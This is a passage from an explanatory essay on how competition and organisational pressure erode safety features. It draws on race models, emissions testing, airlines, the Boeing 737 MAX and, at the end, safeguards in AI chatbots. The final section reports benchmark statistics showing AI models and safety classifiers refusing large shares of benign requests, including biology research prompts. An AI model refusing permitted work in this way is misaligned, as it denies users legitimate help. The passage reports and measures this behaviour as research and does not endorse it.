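|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

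Ignorance is safest in every row, which the paper presents as its surprising result. At the lower enmity, however, the risk is smaller when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own, so publishing more is not always worse. Adding teams does not always raise the risk either. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

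This model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it fits some races better than others. Teams in the model take the full harm of a disaster into account, whereas most of the harm from a car that brakes too late falls on people outside the company. On the other hand, second place brings no reward in the model, while a carmaker with 40% of a market is still in business. The model also leaves out the safety of every team but the winner, though a lagging developer's cars can kill people too, as Uber's did.

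### When rivalry need not lower safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe when AI companies would face such a race. All three worked at OpenAI, so they were writing about their employer's market. They argue that companies ordinarily have some reason to make products safe, because unsafe products lose customers and lead to lawsuits and regulation. Competition weakens that reason if the time and money spent on safety could have sped up development and coming first is worth considerably more than coming second.

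They concede that the second condition may not hold. A company that enters a market late can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and see how regulators respond. If being early brings little advantage, a company loses little by taking time over safety.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make companies in established industries pay for their safety failures. In the two-firm example, this would correspond to an accident cost above 10.

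Where the pressure remains, Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem and list five things that make a company more likely to do its part:

- more trust that the others will do theirs;
- a larger gain if everyone does;
- a smaller loss from being the only one who does;
- a smaller gain from being the only one who doesn't;
- a larger loss if nobody does.

Trust alone would not help the two carmakers, because disabling the brake earns 5 more whatever the rival does. But suppose that a firm that disables it alone also loses 7 in bad publicity, and that nobody remarks on it once both have done so. Disabling alone now earns 48, which is less than 50, while a firm whose rival has already disabled the brake still does better to follow. If p is the probability that the rival keeps its brake, a firm should keep its own when

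50p + 40(1 − p) > 48p + 45(1 − p),

which means when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two firms that trust each other can both stay safe, and a credible rumour about one of them could be enough to change the other's mind. Conditional pledges by AI companies try to influence such expectations.

Companies also compete repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues expect this to discourage them from dropping safety features, since a firm that does so today can expect the others to retaliate. In a repeated version of the example with the original numbers, there is an 80% chance after each year that the two firms will compete for another. Each firm keeps its brake until it sees the other disable one, then disables its own for good. A firm that disables its brake first gains 5 in the first year and loses 5 in every year after that. Since it can expect four of those later years, it does better to keep the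 brake.

But the rival can retaliate only after it notices the change. If that took four years, the expected gain would be about 15 and the expected loss about 10, so disabling the brake would again be worthwhile. A raised trigger threshold could easily go unnoticed for that long.

Not every agreement between rivals helps the public. Companies in a price war also face a collective action problem, but an agreement to stop would deprive their customers of lower prices. Askell and colleagues therefore want companies to cooperate on a minimum level of safety while competing on everything else.

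### An experiment with paired players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other participant for "technological supremacy", and in every round both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development.

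| Result of one round | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Steps forward | 1 | 1.5 |
| Points if the opponent plays Safe | 1 | 2.4 |
| Points if the opponent plays Unsafe | 0.6 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. After every round, the players saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

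That risk was the chance of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. It equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, and one player's choices never endangered the other's earnings.

These rules make a little Unsafe play very tempting, even in the riskiest group. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points but, at a maximum risk of 90%, has a 10% chance of losing them all. That player's expected score is about 99 points.

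The researchers had registered their two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

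The 10% group was added later, after players did not behave as the original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than those in the other two groups, which suggests that people do respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But the comparison was not part of the original plan, and the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans, for example, made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

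The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after seeing their hypotheses fail. Regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants related each choice to what happened in the previous round. In the table, a positive number means that Unsafe became more likely. The p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if there were really none, and the conventional threshold is 0.05, with lower values counting as statistically significant.

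| Regression | Opponent had just played Unsafe | Each step ahead of the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.86 (p < 0.001) | 0.11 (p < 0.1) |
| Full | 0.64 (p = 0.001) | −0.24 (p = 0.11) |
| Full, allowing for the player's first choice | 0.61 (p = 0.002) | −0.30 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model | 0.28 (p = 0.057) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |

The opponent's choice is more clearly associated with playing Unsafe. A coefficient of 0.61 would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%, while the 0.28 in the preregistered model would raise it to only about 57%. That model allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout the race, so part of the apparent reaction to the opponent may be a difference between pairs.

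The evidence that falling behind makes people play Unsafe is weaker. The effect is statistically significant in only one of these analyses, and the simple regression estimates a slight effect in the opposite direction. In the full regressions, the coefficient for position applies only when both players had just played Safe. After both had played Unsafe, the same estimates suggest that the player who was ahead was a little more likely to play Unsafe again.

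The rules may also have produced some of this effect. Because the loser could not suffer a setback, a player who was behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they went on to win or tie. Companies have no such protection, and Uber's rank among its competitors did not reduce the consequences of the Tempe crash.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies. Always playing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, it was best to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, to start with Safe and then copy. The simulation matched the broad pattern of the experiment only when the researchers added a lot of random behaviour, and they had chosen its strategies after seeing how the participants played. The simulation shows that copying a rival can be sensible in this game, but it doesn't independently test why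 people did so.

For companies, the experiment is modest evidence that people tend to follow a rival who takes risks. It cannot show how much rivalry adds to risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds, with no one else to hurt and no colleagues, lawyers or regulators to answer to. They also learned at once what their opponent had done, while a company may never find out that a competitor has changed a threshold. The researchers caution that their regressions do not establish cause and effect.

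### What happened among garages and airlines

Vehicle-emissions testing offers evidence from real businesses on a much larger scale. New York State requires drivers to have their cars tested and licenses private garages to do it. A garage that fails a car protects the public from pollution but annoys its customer, who can go elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price.

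Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.09 points after the researchers adjusted for the cars' age, mileage and model. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that one more competitor led a facility to pass about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times this effect.

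Denser areas might have cleaner cars or better mechanics, so the researchers checked for this in several ways. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and utilities, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more facilities nearby. Among the rest, new facilities, which had customers to win, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

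The most telling evidence that competition encourages dishonest passes comes from a rule that differed by model year. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that need substantial driving before they are ready again. The rules allowed two unready indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Cleaner cars or better repairs would not easily explain why the effect stopped after model year 2000.

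The researchers inferred the cheating from these patterns rather than observing it, and they did not assign competitors to garages at random. Still, this is the strongest evidence here that rivalry itself weakens a safeguard, because it comes from real firms with differing numbers of competitors and includes a comparison group with no customers to lose.

The evidence from airlines is less direct. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the finances and accidents of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

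This estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. That makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The relationship appeared mainly among smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect of profits on accidents at the largest ones. Reports of near-accidents from 1981 to 1986 show a similar pattern among small and medium-sized airlines, though airlines may differ in how many they report.

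BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes later work by a researcher named Madsen, who studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, which complicates the idea that poorer airlines are less safe. For every 10% by which an airline's performance deviated from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. Madsen did not think managers were consciously cutting safety to reach a target.

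Both studies measure airlines' finances rather than rivalry, and margins can be squeezed by a recession or expensive fuel as well as by competition. The end of economic regulation in 1978 is a better test of rivalry, because the government had suppressed price competition until then. In a review of the research, Rose described the worry that growing price competition would lead airlines to cut the aspects of quality that passengers find hard to observe.

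The accident figures do not support this. Rose found no rise in risk after 1978. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites several other analyses with the same result. It also reports that Rose extended the 1955 to 1977 accident trend forward and found that actual rates up to 1986 were close to it or slightly below. Accidents might have fallen faster without the new competition, but there is no sign of a race to the bottom among the large airlines.

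### Competing on safety

One objection to the whole argument is that firms also compete by being safer, and the airlines' record supports this. A carmaker can advertise a better emergency brake, and it loses sales if its cars hurt their drivers. If so, rivalry could make a developer improve a safety feature it would otherwise have neglected.

Askell and colleagues accept that competition can make products safer if buyers have accurate information about how safe each product is, prefer the safer one and act on that preference. They doubt that buyers of AI systems have this information. Passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and a complex AI model is at least as hard for its users to judge. Users could wait to see which products cause accidents, but by then people would have been hurt.

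In the two-firm example, whether disabling the brake pays can depend heavily on what buyers can see. Suppose that only one firm disables its brake, and that it gains 10 in sales if no buyer can tell that its car protects people less, but loses 15 if every buyer can. If a fraction v of buyers can tell, its sales change by 10 − 25v. With the accident cost still at 5, disabling the brake pays only if fewer than 20% of buyers can tell. Between 20% and 40%, it still brings in sales, but too few to cover the accidents. Above 40%, the firm loses customers to the rival that kept its brake, so competition rewards safety even before accident costs are counted.

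The percentages are invented, like the rest of the example, but they are hard to reach when buyers cannot see a trigger threshold. Crash-test ratings help by letting buyers compare some differences that would otherwise be hidden.

Well-informed customers may still choose the less safe option if the harm falls on someone else. The drivers in New York could tell whether a garage had passed their car, and many preferred the lenient one because other people breathed most of the pollution. A plane crash harms the airline's own passengers, and Rose notes that employees and insurers also have strong reasons to watch an airline's safety. This difference may help explain why competition weakened the emissions tests but did not visibly make flying more dangerous, although the airlines also had a federal safety regulator throughout.

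A self-driving car falls between these cases. Passengers have good reason to want a car that protects them in a crash, so rivals may well compete on that. But braking for a pedestrian mainly protects someone who has no say in which car the passenger chooses, and the passenger feels every needless stop.

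## How the decision is made inside a company

Different people in a company hear the complaints, set the targets, write the software and approve the changes. Perhaps none of them ever weighs false alarms against misses, although the examples so far have treated the company as a single decision-maker that does. A safety feature can therefore grow weaker without anyone thinking they had chosen to accept more danger.

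### From a complaint to a weaker feature

The emergency brake described earlier makes 1,000 needless stops and 9.5 correct ones per million miles. The process begins with complaints about the needless stops. Almost nobody writes in to praise the correct ones, so the people who read customer feedback learn only about the feature's drawbacks.

Managers then turn the complaints into a target, such as fewer hard stops per thousand miles. Hard stops are easy to count from the cars' records, but the count includes necessary stops, so a team could reduce it to zero by disconnecting the brake. Uber's limit on "bad experiences", which included harsh braking, had a similar weakness.

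Next, an engineer proposes a delay like Uber's. Suppose it would prevent 900 of the 1,000 needless stops, along with half of the correct ones. Hard stops, the only thing the target measures, would fall by about 90%. Using the earlier harm values, the delay would prevent 900 units of harm and cause 4,750, but nobody will know how much harm it would cause unless someone estimates how many emergencies the delayed brake would miss. If the engineer calls the proposal a comfort adjustment, the people who review safety changes may never see it.

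A careful manager asks for a road test before approving the change. Over 20,000 miles, the delay would on average prevent about 18 needless stops and cause about 0.1 missed emergencies, so there is roughly a 91% chance that the test would show no harm. The manager sees a large improvement and no apparent harm. The manager may also be responsible for launching on time, which is one reason to have someone who isn't responsible for the schedule approve such changes.

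A good record of the approval would include how much protection the company gave up and which other safeguard now has to make up for it. Without it, the team in charge of driver warnings might soften them the next year, assuming that the brake still acts immediately.

Someone, perhaps a test driver or a new engineer, may still notice the danger, but they are likely to tell the colleague responsible for the feature, who already believes the change is fine. A manager who could stop the launch may never hear the warning, or may hear it only after restoring the feature has become expensive. Each month without a crash also makes the warning look exaggerated, although a small fleet would probably go a long time without one even if the warning were right.

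### Four explanations

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explain the effect of the target in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. In the simplest version, the employee cares how much they work but not how they divide the time. If the employer pays a bonus for a smooth ride and nothing for protection, an hour moved from protection to smoothness earns the employee a little more for the same amount of work, so even a tiny bonus leads them to spend all their time on smoothness.

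Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, and the work's value is the hours spent on smoothness times the hours spent on protection, because the product is worthless without both. An even split is worth 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for smoothness leads the engineer to spend all 40 hours on it, which is worth 40 × 0 = 0. With a flat salary, the engineer has no reason to refuse an instruction to divide the time evenly. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that in this case the employer should pay no bonus, even for the task it can measure perfectly. If the tasks compete less directly for time, the bonus shifts only some of the effort.

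In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen examines what happens when many people each save a little. He pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, too much work, and unsafe operation. Managers push people away from economic failure, and people move away from too much work because they want to save effort. Methods vary from day to day, and both pressures favour variations that lead towards unsafe operation. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while the campaigns continue.

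People don't notice how close they are to the limit of safe operation, because hazardous systems have several defences and losing one has no visible effect. Suppose an accident happens only if two independent defences both fail, and each fails in 10% of emergencies. Both then fail in 1% of emergencies. Two departments each relax their own defence until it fails half the time. Each assumes the other defence is unchanged and estimates the combined risk at 5%, but it is now 25%.

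Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to people in separate departments who were each trying to keep costs down when they made choices about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules, docking and the ship's design. None of them could see in their daily work how these choices combined. He thought that preventing the final mistake in such a case would only postpone the accident until some other mistake triggered it.

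In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied people who did see the warning signs. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer had found damaged seals after earlier flights. They analysed the damage, decided that enough margin remained, and formally accepted the risk. Damage that had first seemed alarming then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers followed the rules and did not feel that they were trading lives for the schedule, because pressure to launch had shaped what they considered a reasonable decision.

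Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argues in *The ETTO Principle* (2009), named after the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, that people take shortcuts because nobody has time to check everything. They assume that a familiar-looking problem is the familiar one, that a colleague has already checked, or that someone will check later. These assumptions are usually right, and an organisation that banned them would get little done. Rasmussen similarly notes that civil servants can strike simply by following all their rules. Hollnagel concludes that accidents come from the same habits as ordinary success, and that a shortcut looks reckless only in hindsight.

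All four explanations can apply to the same company, and none requires anyone to want an accident. They differ mainly in what people know when they weaken a safeguard.

| Account | What the people involved know | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Holmström and Milgrom | That they are neglecting an unmeasured task | Effort follows bonuses and targets |
| Rasmussen | Their own part, but not the combined effect | Separate departments weaken different defences |
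| Vaughan | That something abnormal happened, which they now consider acceptable | People review repeated warnings and accept them |
| Hollnagel | That they are saving time in a way that usually works | People skip checks that they think unnecessary or leave to others |

Holmström and Milgrom's account comes closest to describing a knowing choice, since their employee understands that he is trading safety for money. Vaughan's engineers would deny that they were giving up any safety. Removing a bonus would do little to change the mind of someone who, like them, sincerely believes the product is safe.

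Concealment is useful evidence here. People who hide a problem presumably expect others to object, which fits poorly with the sincere belief that Vaughan describes or the routine shortcuts that interest Hollnagel. But concealment doesn't prove that they expected harm, since they may have thought the product was safe and wanted only to avoid the expense of convincing a regulator.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

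Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the decisions at Boeing in detail. Investigators collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews for it. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Boeing emails and slides it quotes are therefore stronger evidence than its verdicts on the company.

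In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he doubted the company would put new engines on the 737, and that an entirely new aircraft was probably the right answer. American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, then warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, according to New York Times reporting cited by the House Committee. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to re-engine the 737. An industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

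Airlines would find the 737 MAX more attractive if pilots who already flew the previous 737 didn't need expensive retraining, so Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required such training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. A $1 million discount was about 7% to 8% of the $12 million to $15 million that the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing was making on each aircraft.

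A safety feature could make Boeing's 737 MAX look worse than its competitor even if it never raised a false alarm. If the feature changed what pilots had to know, it might lead to simulator training, which would cost the airline money and weaken Boeing's sales argument.

### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings than the old ones. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which could cause a stall, a dangerous loss of lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one.

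In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, until the pilots could not recover. These too were false alarms, since neither plane was stalling. A needless dive can kill everyone on board, whereas a needless stop by a car usually does little harm, so the threshold rule requires much stronger evidence for MCAS to act than for a car to stop. If each sensor independently misread on one flight in 100,000 (an invented figure), requiring both to agree would reduce false activations to at most one in 10 billion flights. But MCAS might then not act if a sensor failed during a real approach to a stall.

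Boeing employees had found parts of the problem years earlier. In November 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a wrongful activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The following June, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

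An authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to check compliance on its behalf, took part in that decision and agreed with the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. After the crashes, Congress tightened the system that lets company employees do these checks.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speeds. A few hours later, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who approved this did not know about the redesign. The House Committee found no evidence of whether the pilot knew about it then, and could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

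Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. When MCAS worked against a pilot on a test flight that June, a representative brought up the danger of faulty sensor readings, and an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the aircraft badly out of balance.

These warnings apparently did not reach Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who had approved the redesign. He told investigators that he had not known at the time that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He relied on his engineers' advice, although none of them reported directly to him.

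### Protection that was missing or broken

Uber switched off a braking system that already worked in ordinary Volvos. The House Committee, by contrast, mostly describes protective features that Boeing never fitted, and one that it fitted but left broken.

| Protection | Status on the MAX | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that the two angle sensors disagree | Standard, but broken on more than 80% of aircraft | Found the fault in 2017 and postponed the repair until 2020 |
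| Display that ranks faults by urgency | Never fitted | Obtained an exception from the FAA |
| Computed airspeed, to check the measured speed | Never fitted | Rejected an engineer's request in 2013 |
| Separate indicator that MCAS had failed to activate | Never fitted | Made it part of another alert |
| Comparison of both sensors before MCAS acts | Never fitted | Planned it after the crashes |

The sensor alert was meant to work on every Boeing 737 MAX, but the software made it work only with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing publicly blamed its supplier, although Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 and missed the fault. It identified the problem in August 2017 and decided the next month not to fix it until a new version of the aircraft launched in 2020. An authorized representative consented to the delay. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent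 it, and by the time of the Lion Air crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the broken alert.

A broken warning can be worse than none, because pilots may assume that nothing is wrong when it stays silent. Boeing's August 2018 manual for Lion Air described the alert as working. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault on its flight to Jakarta. A working alert might have led mechanics to the sensor that evening, though this is far from certain. It would not have helped Ethiopian Airlines' mechanics, because their aircraft had no known fault before its sensor failed just after takeoff.

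Boeing's reasons for leaving out the fault display are unusually well documented. Such displays, or Airbus's equivalent, had been common on newly certified airliners since 1982. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing employees warned that installing one would threaten the budget and schedule and significantly affect pilot training. They proposed persuading the FAA that the safety benefit did not justify the cost, and asked finance staff to help structure the "cost story". The FAA accepted the argument. Some experts think the display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

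The engineer who asked for computed airspeed in 2013 met similar objections. Boeing had this system on its 787, but managers rejected it for the MAX because of the cost and because it might lead to simulator training. The separate MCAS indicator is a weaker example of lost protection because it was originally meant to tell pilots when MCAS had failed to activate, whereas in the crashes MCAS activated when it should not have.

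Boeing also had evidence that some of the people whose job was to raise such problems didn't feel free to do so. In an internal survey in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and doesn't show which decisions the pressure changed.

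In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the Boeing plant that built the 737 MAX, wrote to the general manager of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told the manager the military would halt production in such circumstances, and that the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to raise production.

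### What people at Boeing knew

Rasmussen's account fits the overall pattern best. Separate decisions removed the check between sensors, the mention of MCAS in the manual, the simulator training and the working alert, each of which might have made up for the loss of another. The people involved often did not know about one another's decisions. Teal did not know what his test pilot had found, the FAA officials who approved the shorter manual did not know that MCAS had become more powerful, and the supplier wrongly believed that Boeing had told airlines about the broken alert.

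Several of these gaps are also the kind of shortcut Hollnagel describes. Teal trusted that his engineers had checked the design, and Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after changing the design. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics to save money. Cuts like this may have worked well on earlier aircraft, and the House Committee does not show that the extra testing would have exposed the faults in MCAS.

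The evidence for Vaughan's explanation is mixed. Boeing repeated the 10-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 without changing the design, which suggests that employees had become used to a finding that should have worried them. But the shuttle's seals had gone through formal reviews that included the customer, NASA, whereas the House investigators found no evidence that Boeing had shared the 10-second result with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

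Boeing rewarded people for meeting targets, as Holmström and Milgrom would expect. Teal received restricted stock after the first flight, partly for keeping the programme on schedule. A month after the FAA provisionally agreed that simulators were unnecessary, the technical pilots won a company award for their work on training. In December 2017 the chief technical pilot boasted to a colleague about how much money he had saved Boeing by talking airlines out of simulator training. None of this proves that a bonus or award caused a particular design choice. The aim of avoiding simulators came from the company's sales strategy, so it would have influenced even engineers who received no reward.

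The documents show that Boeing employees knew the alert was broken and some protective systems were missing, and that they explicitly weighed such systems against cost and training. They also withheld information. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) lists "deception by the company" among the investigators' findings. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year. The documents quoted by the House investigators do not show that anyone expected a crash. Those involved may have believed the aircraft was safe and treated further scrutiny mainly as an expense.

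### Boeing's reply and the limits of rivalry as an explanation

Senior Boeing managers defended the MAX by saying that the company had followed the required process. Teal told the House Committee that designing and certifying the aircraft through that process had established that it was safe. An unfinished FAA review in February 2019 also found that the certification of MCAS had not broken any regulations. Boeing did not have to share the 10-second result, and the FAA said that its safety rules did not require the sensor alert, although the alert had to work once it was part of the approved design.

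This is a serious answer to the charge that Boeing broke the rules, but it does little to show whether the design was safe. The House investigators took the FAA's finding as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing still maintained that leaving MCAS out of pilots' training was justified. But its chief engineer for airliners later acknowledged that MCAS had contributed to that crash, and in January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for MAX pilots.

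Mistakes by other organisations help to explain the accidents, but were made too late to have influenced Boeing's design. An American repair shop had supplied Lion Air with a miscalibrated sensor, and the mechanic who installed it provided photographs of the repair that turned out to show a different aircraft. After the flight to Jakarta, the captain did not record that his crew had regained control by cutting power to the system that MCAS was moving. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the MAX keep flying.

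Competition with Airbus helps explain the design. The evidence is more direct than in Uber's case, because a threatened loss of orders led Boeing to choose a re-engined 737. But Airbus had its own equivalent of the fault display that the MAX lacked, so Boeing was not copying a competitor that had dropped a safety feature. The slides and emails about individual features mention cost, schedule and training rather than Airbus. Airlines would have liked cheaper training even if Boeing had been the only seller, although a rival's offer gave them more power to demand it.

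Boeing was not short of money. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends, according to the economist William Lazonick, who argues that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. Current and former employees told the House investigators that financial goals had gradually displaced engineering ones since Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The 787 offers some evidence that competition from the A320neo was not the only cause of Boeing's safety failures. Its batteries caught fire in 2013, and the NTSB found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight on that aircraft too, even though Boeing had designed it from scratch before Airbus launched the A320neo.

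## Safeguards loosened in AI chatbots and models

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change the model's safeguards for every user within hours. Outsiders may notice only that the model refuses less often. The company's records show how often each safeguard is triggered, so false alarms are fairly easy to find. Dangerous requests that get through are harder to find because they look much like any other answered request in those records.

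### The safeguards and what they cost

Developers train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. They score the model's answers on qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety, then adjust the model to produce more high-scoring answers. If they give more weight to pleasing users, the model may become less cautious even though nobody has removed a safety feature.

A safety classifier works separately from the main model. It is usually a smaller model that checks each request, and often the answer as it appears, and blocks the exchange when the estimated danger passes a threshold. Some companies let business customers change that threshold. Google, for example, lets developers who build on its Gemini models choose how likely harm must seem before a filter blocks an answer, in categories such as harassment and dangerous content.

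Before releasing a new version, developers also test it with standard sets of questions, ask experienced staff to try it, and sometimes give it to a small group of users. Some companies limit who may use their most capable models and record what those users ask.

Safeguards can make a model refuse harmless requests, classifiers use computing power, testing delays the launch, and stored records reduce users' privacy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) measures two of these drawbacks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited content, which they call a constitution. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run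 the model by 23.7%.

At a rate of 19 extra refusals per 5,000 conversations, a service that handles a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them, and its computing bill would rise by almost a quarter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added refusals and computing limited how practical the system was to deploy.

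### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal with requests that sound dangerous but are meant to be harmless. Recent models refuse few of the requests in the older collections, so those tests no longer distinguish well between models. A harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, still does. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard. A classifier blocked 17.4%, and the model refused another 6.2%.

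Nearly three-quarters of this over-refusal came from the classifier, so retraining the model to be more helpful would have left most of it in place. Testing the model without the classifier could also have missed most of it.

Measured refusal rates also depend on the counting method. A simple method is to search for the phrases that refusals usually begin with. Across a larger pool of prompts, some of them harmful or controversial, this gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judging the whole answer gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. The search undercounted Opus 5's refusals, giving 7.0% against 11.5%, because the model tended to refuse in a conversational tone that the search didn't detect.

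Specialists can face far more refusals than such averages suggest. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biology research prompts, running each prompt five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time overall and 91.7% of the time on benign prompts. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, refused 0.6% of the time overall.

A customer who works in biology would find Mistral's model more useful than Opus 4.7, and a ranking by fewest refusals would put it near the top. But some of the prompts were borderline requests, and Mistral's model refused only once in 180 attempts, so it must have answered nearly all of those too. Opus 4.7 refused every borderline request and almost every benign one. Neither model was good at telling borderline requests from benign ones, so they differ mainly in how readily they refuse. The refusal rate for benign requests is also based on only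 12 prompts, and some models' refusal rates depended heavily on how the researchers framed the requests. Amazon Nova Pro's overall rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under a different framing.

### A better filter or a looser one

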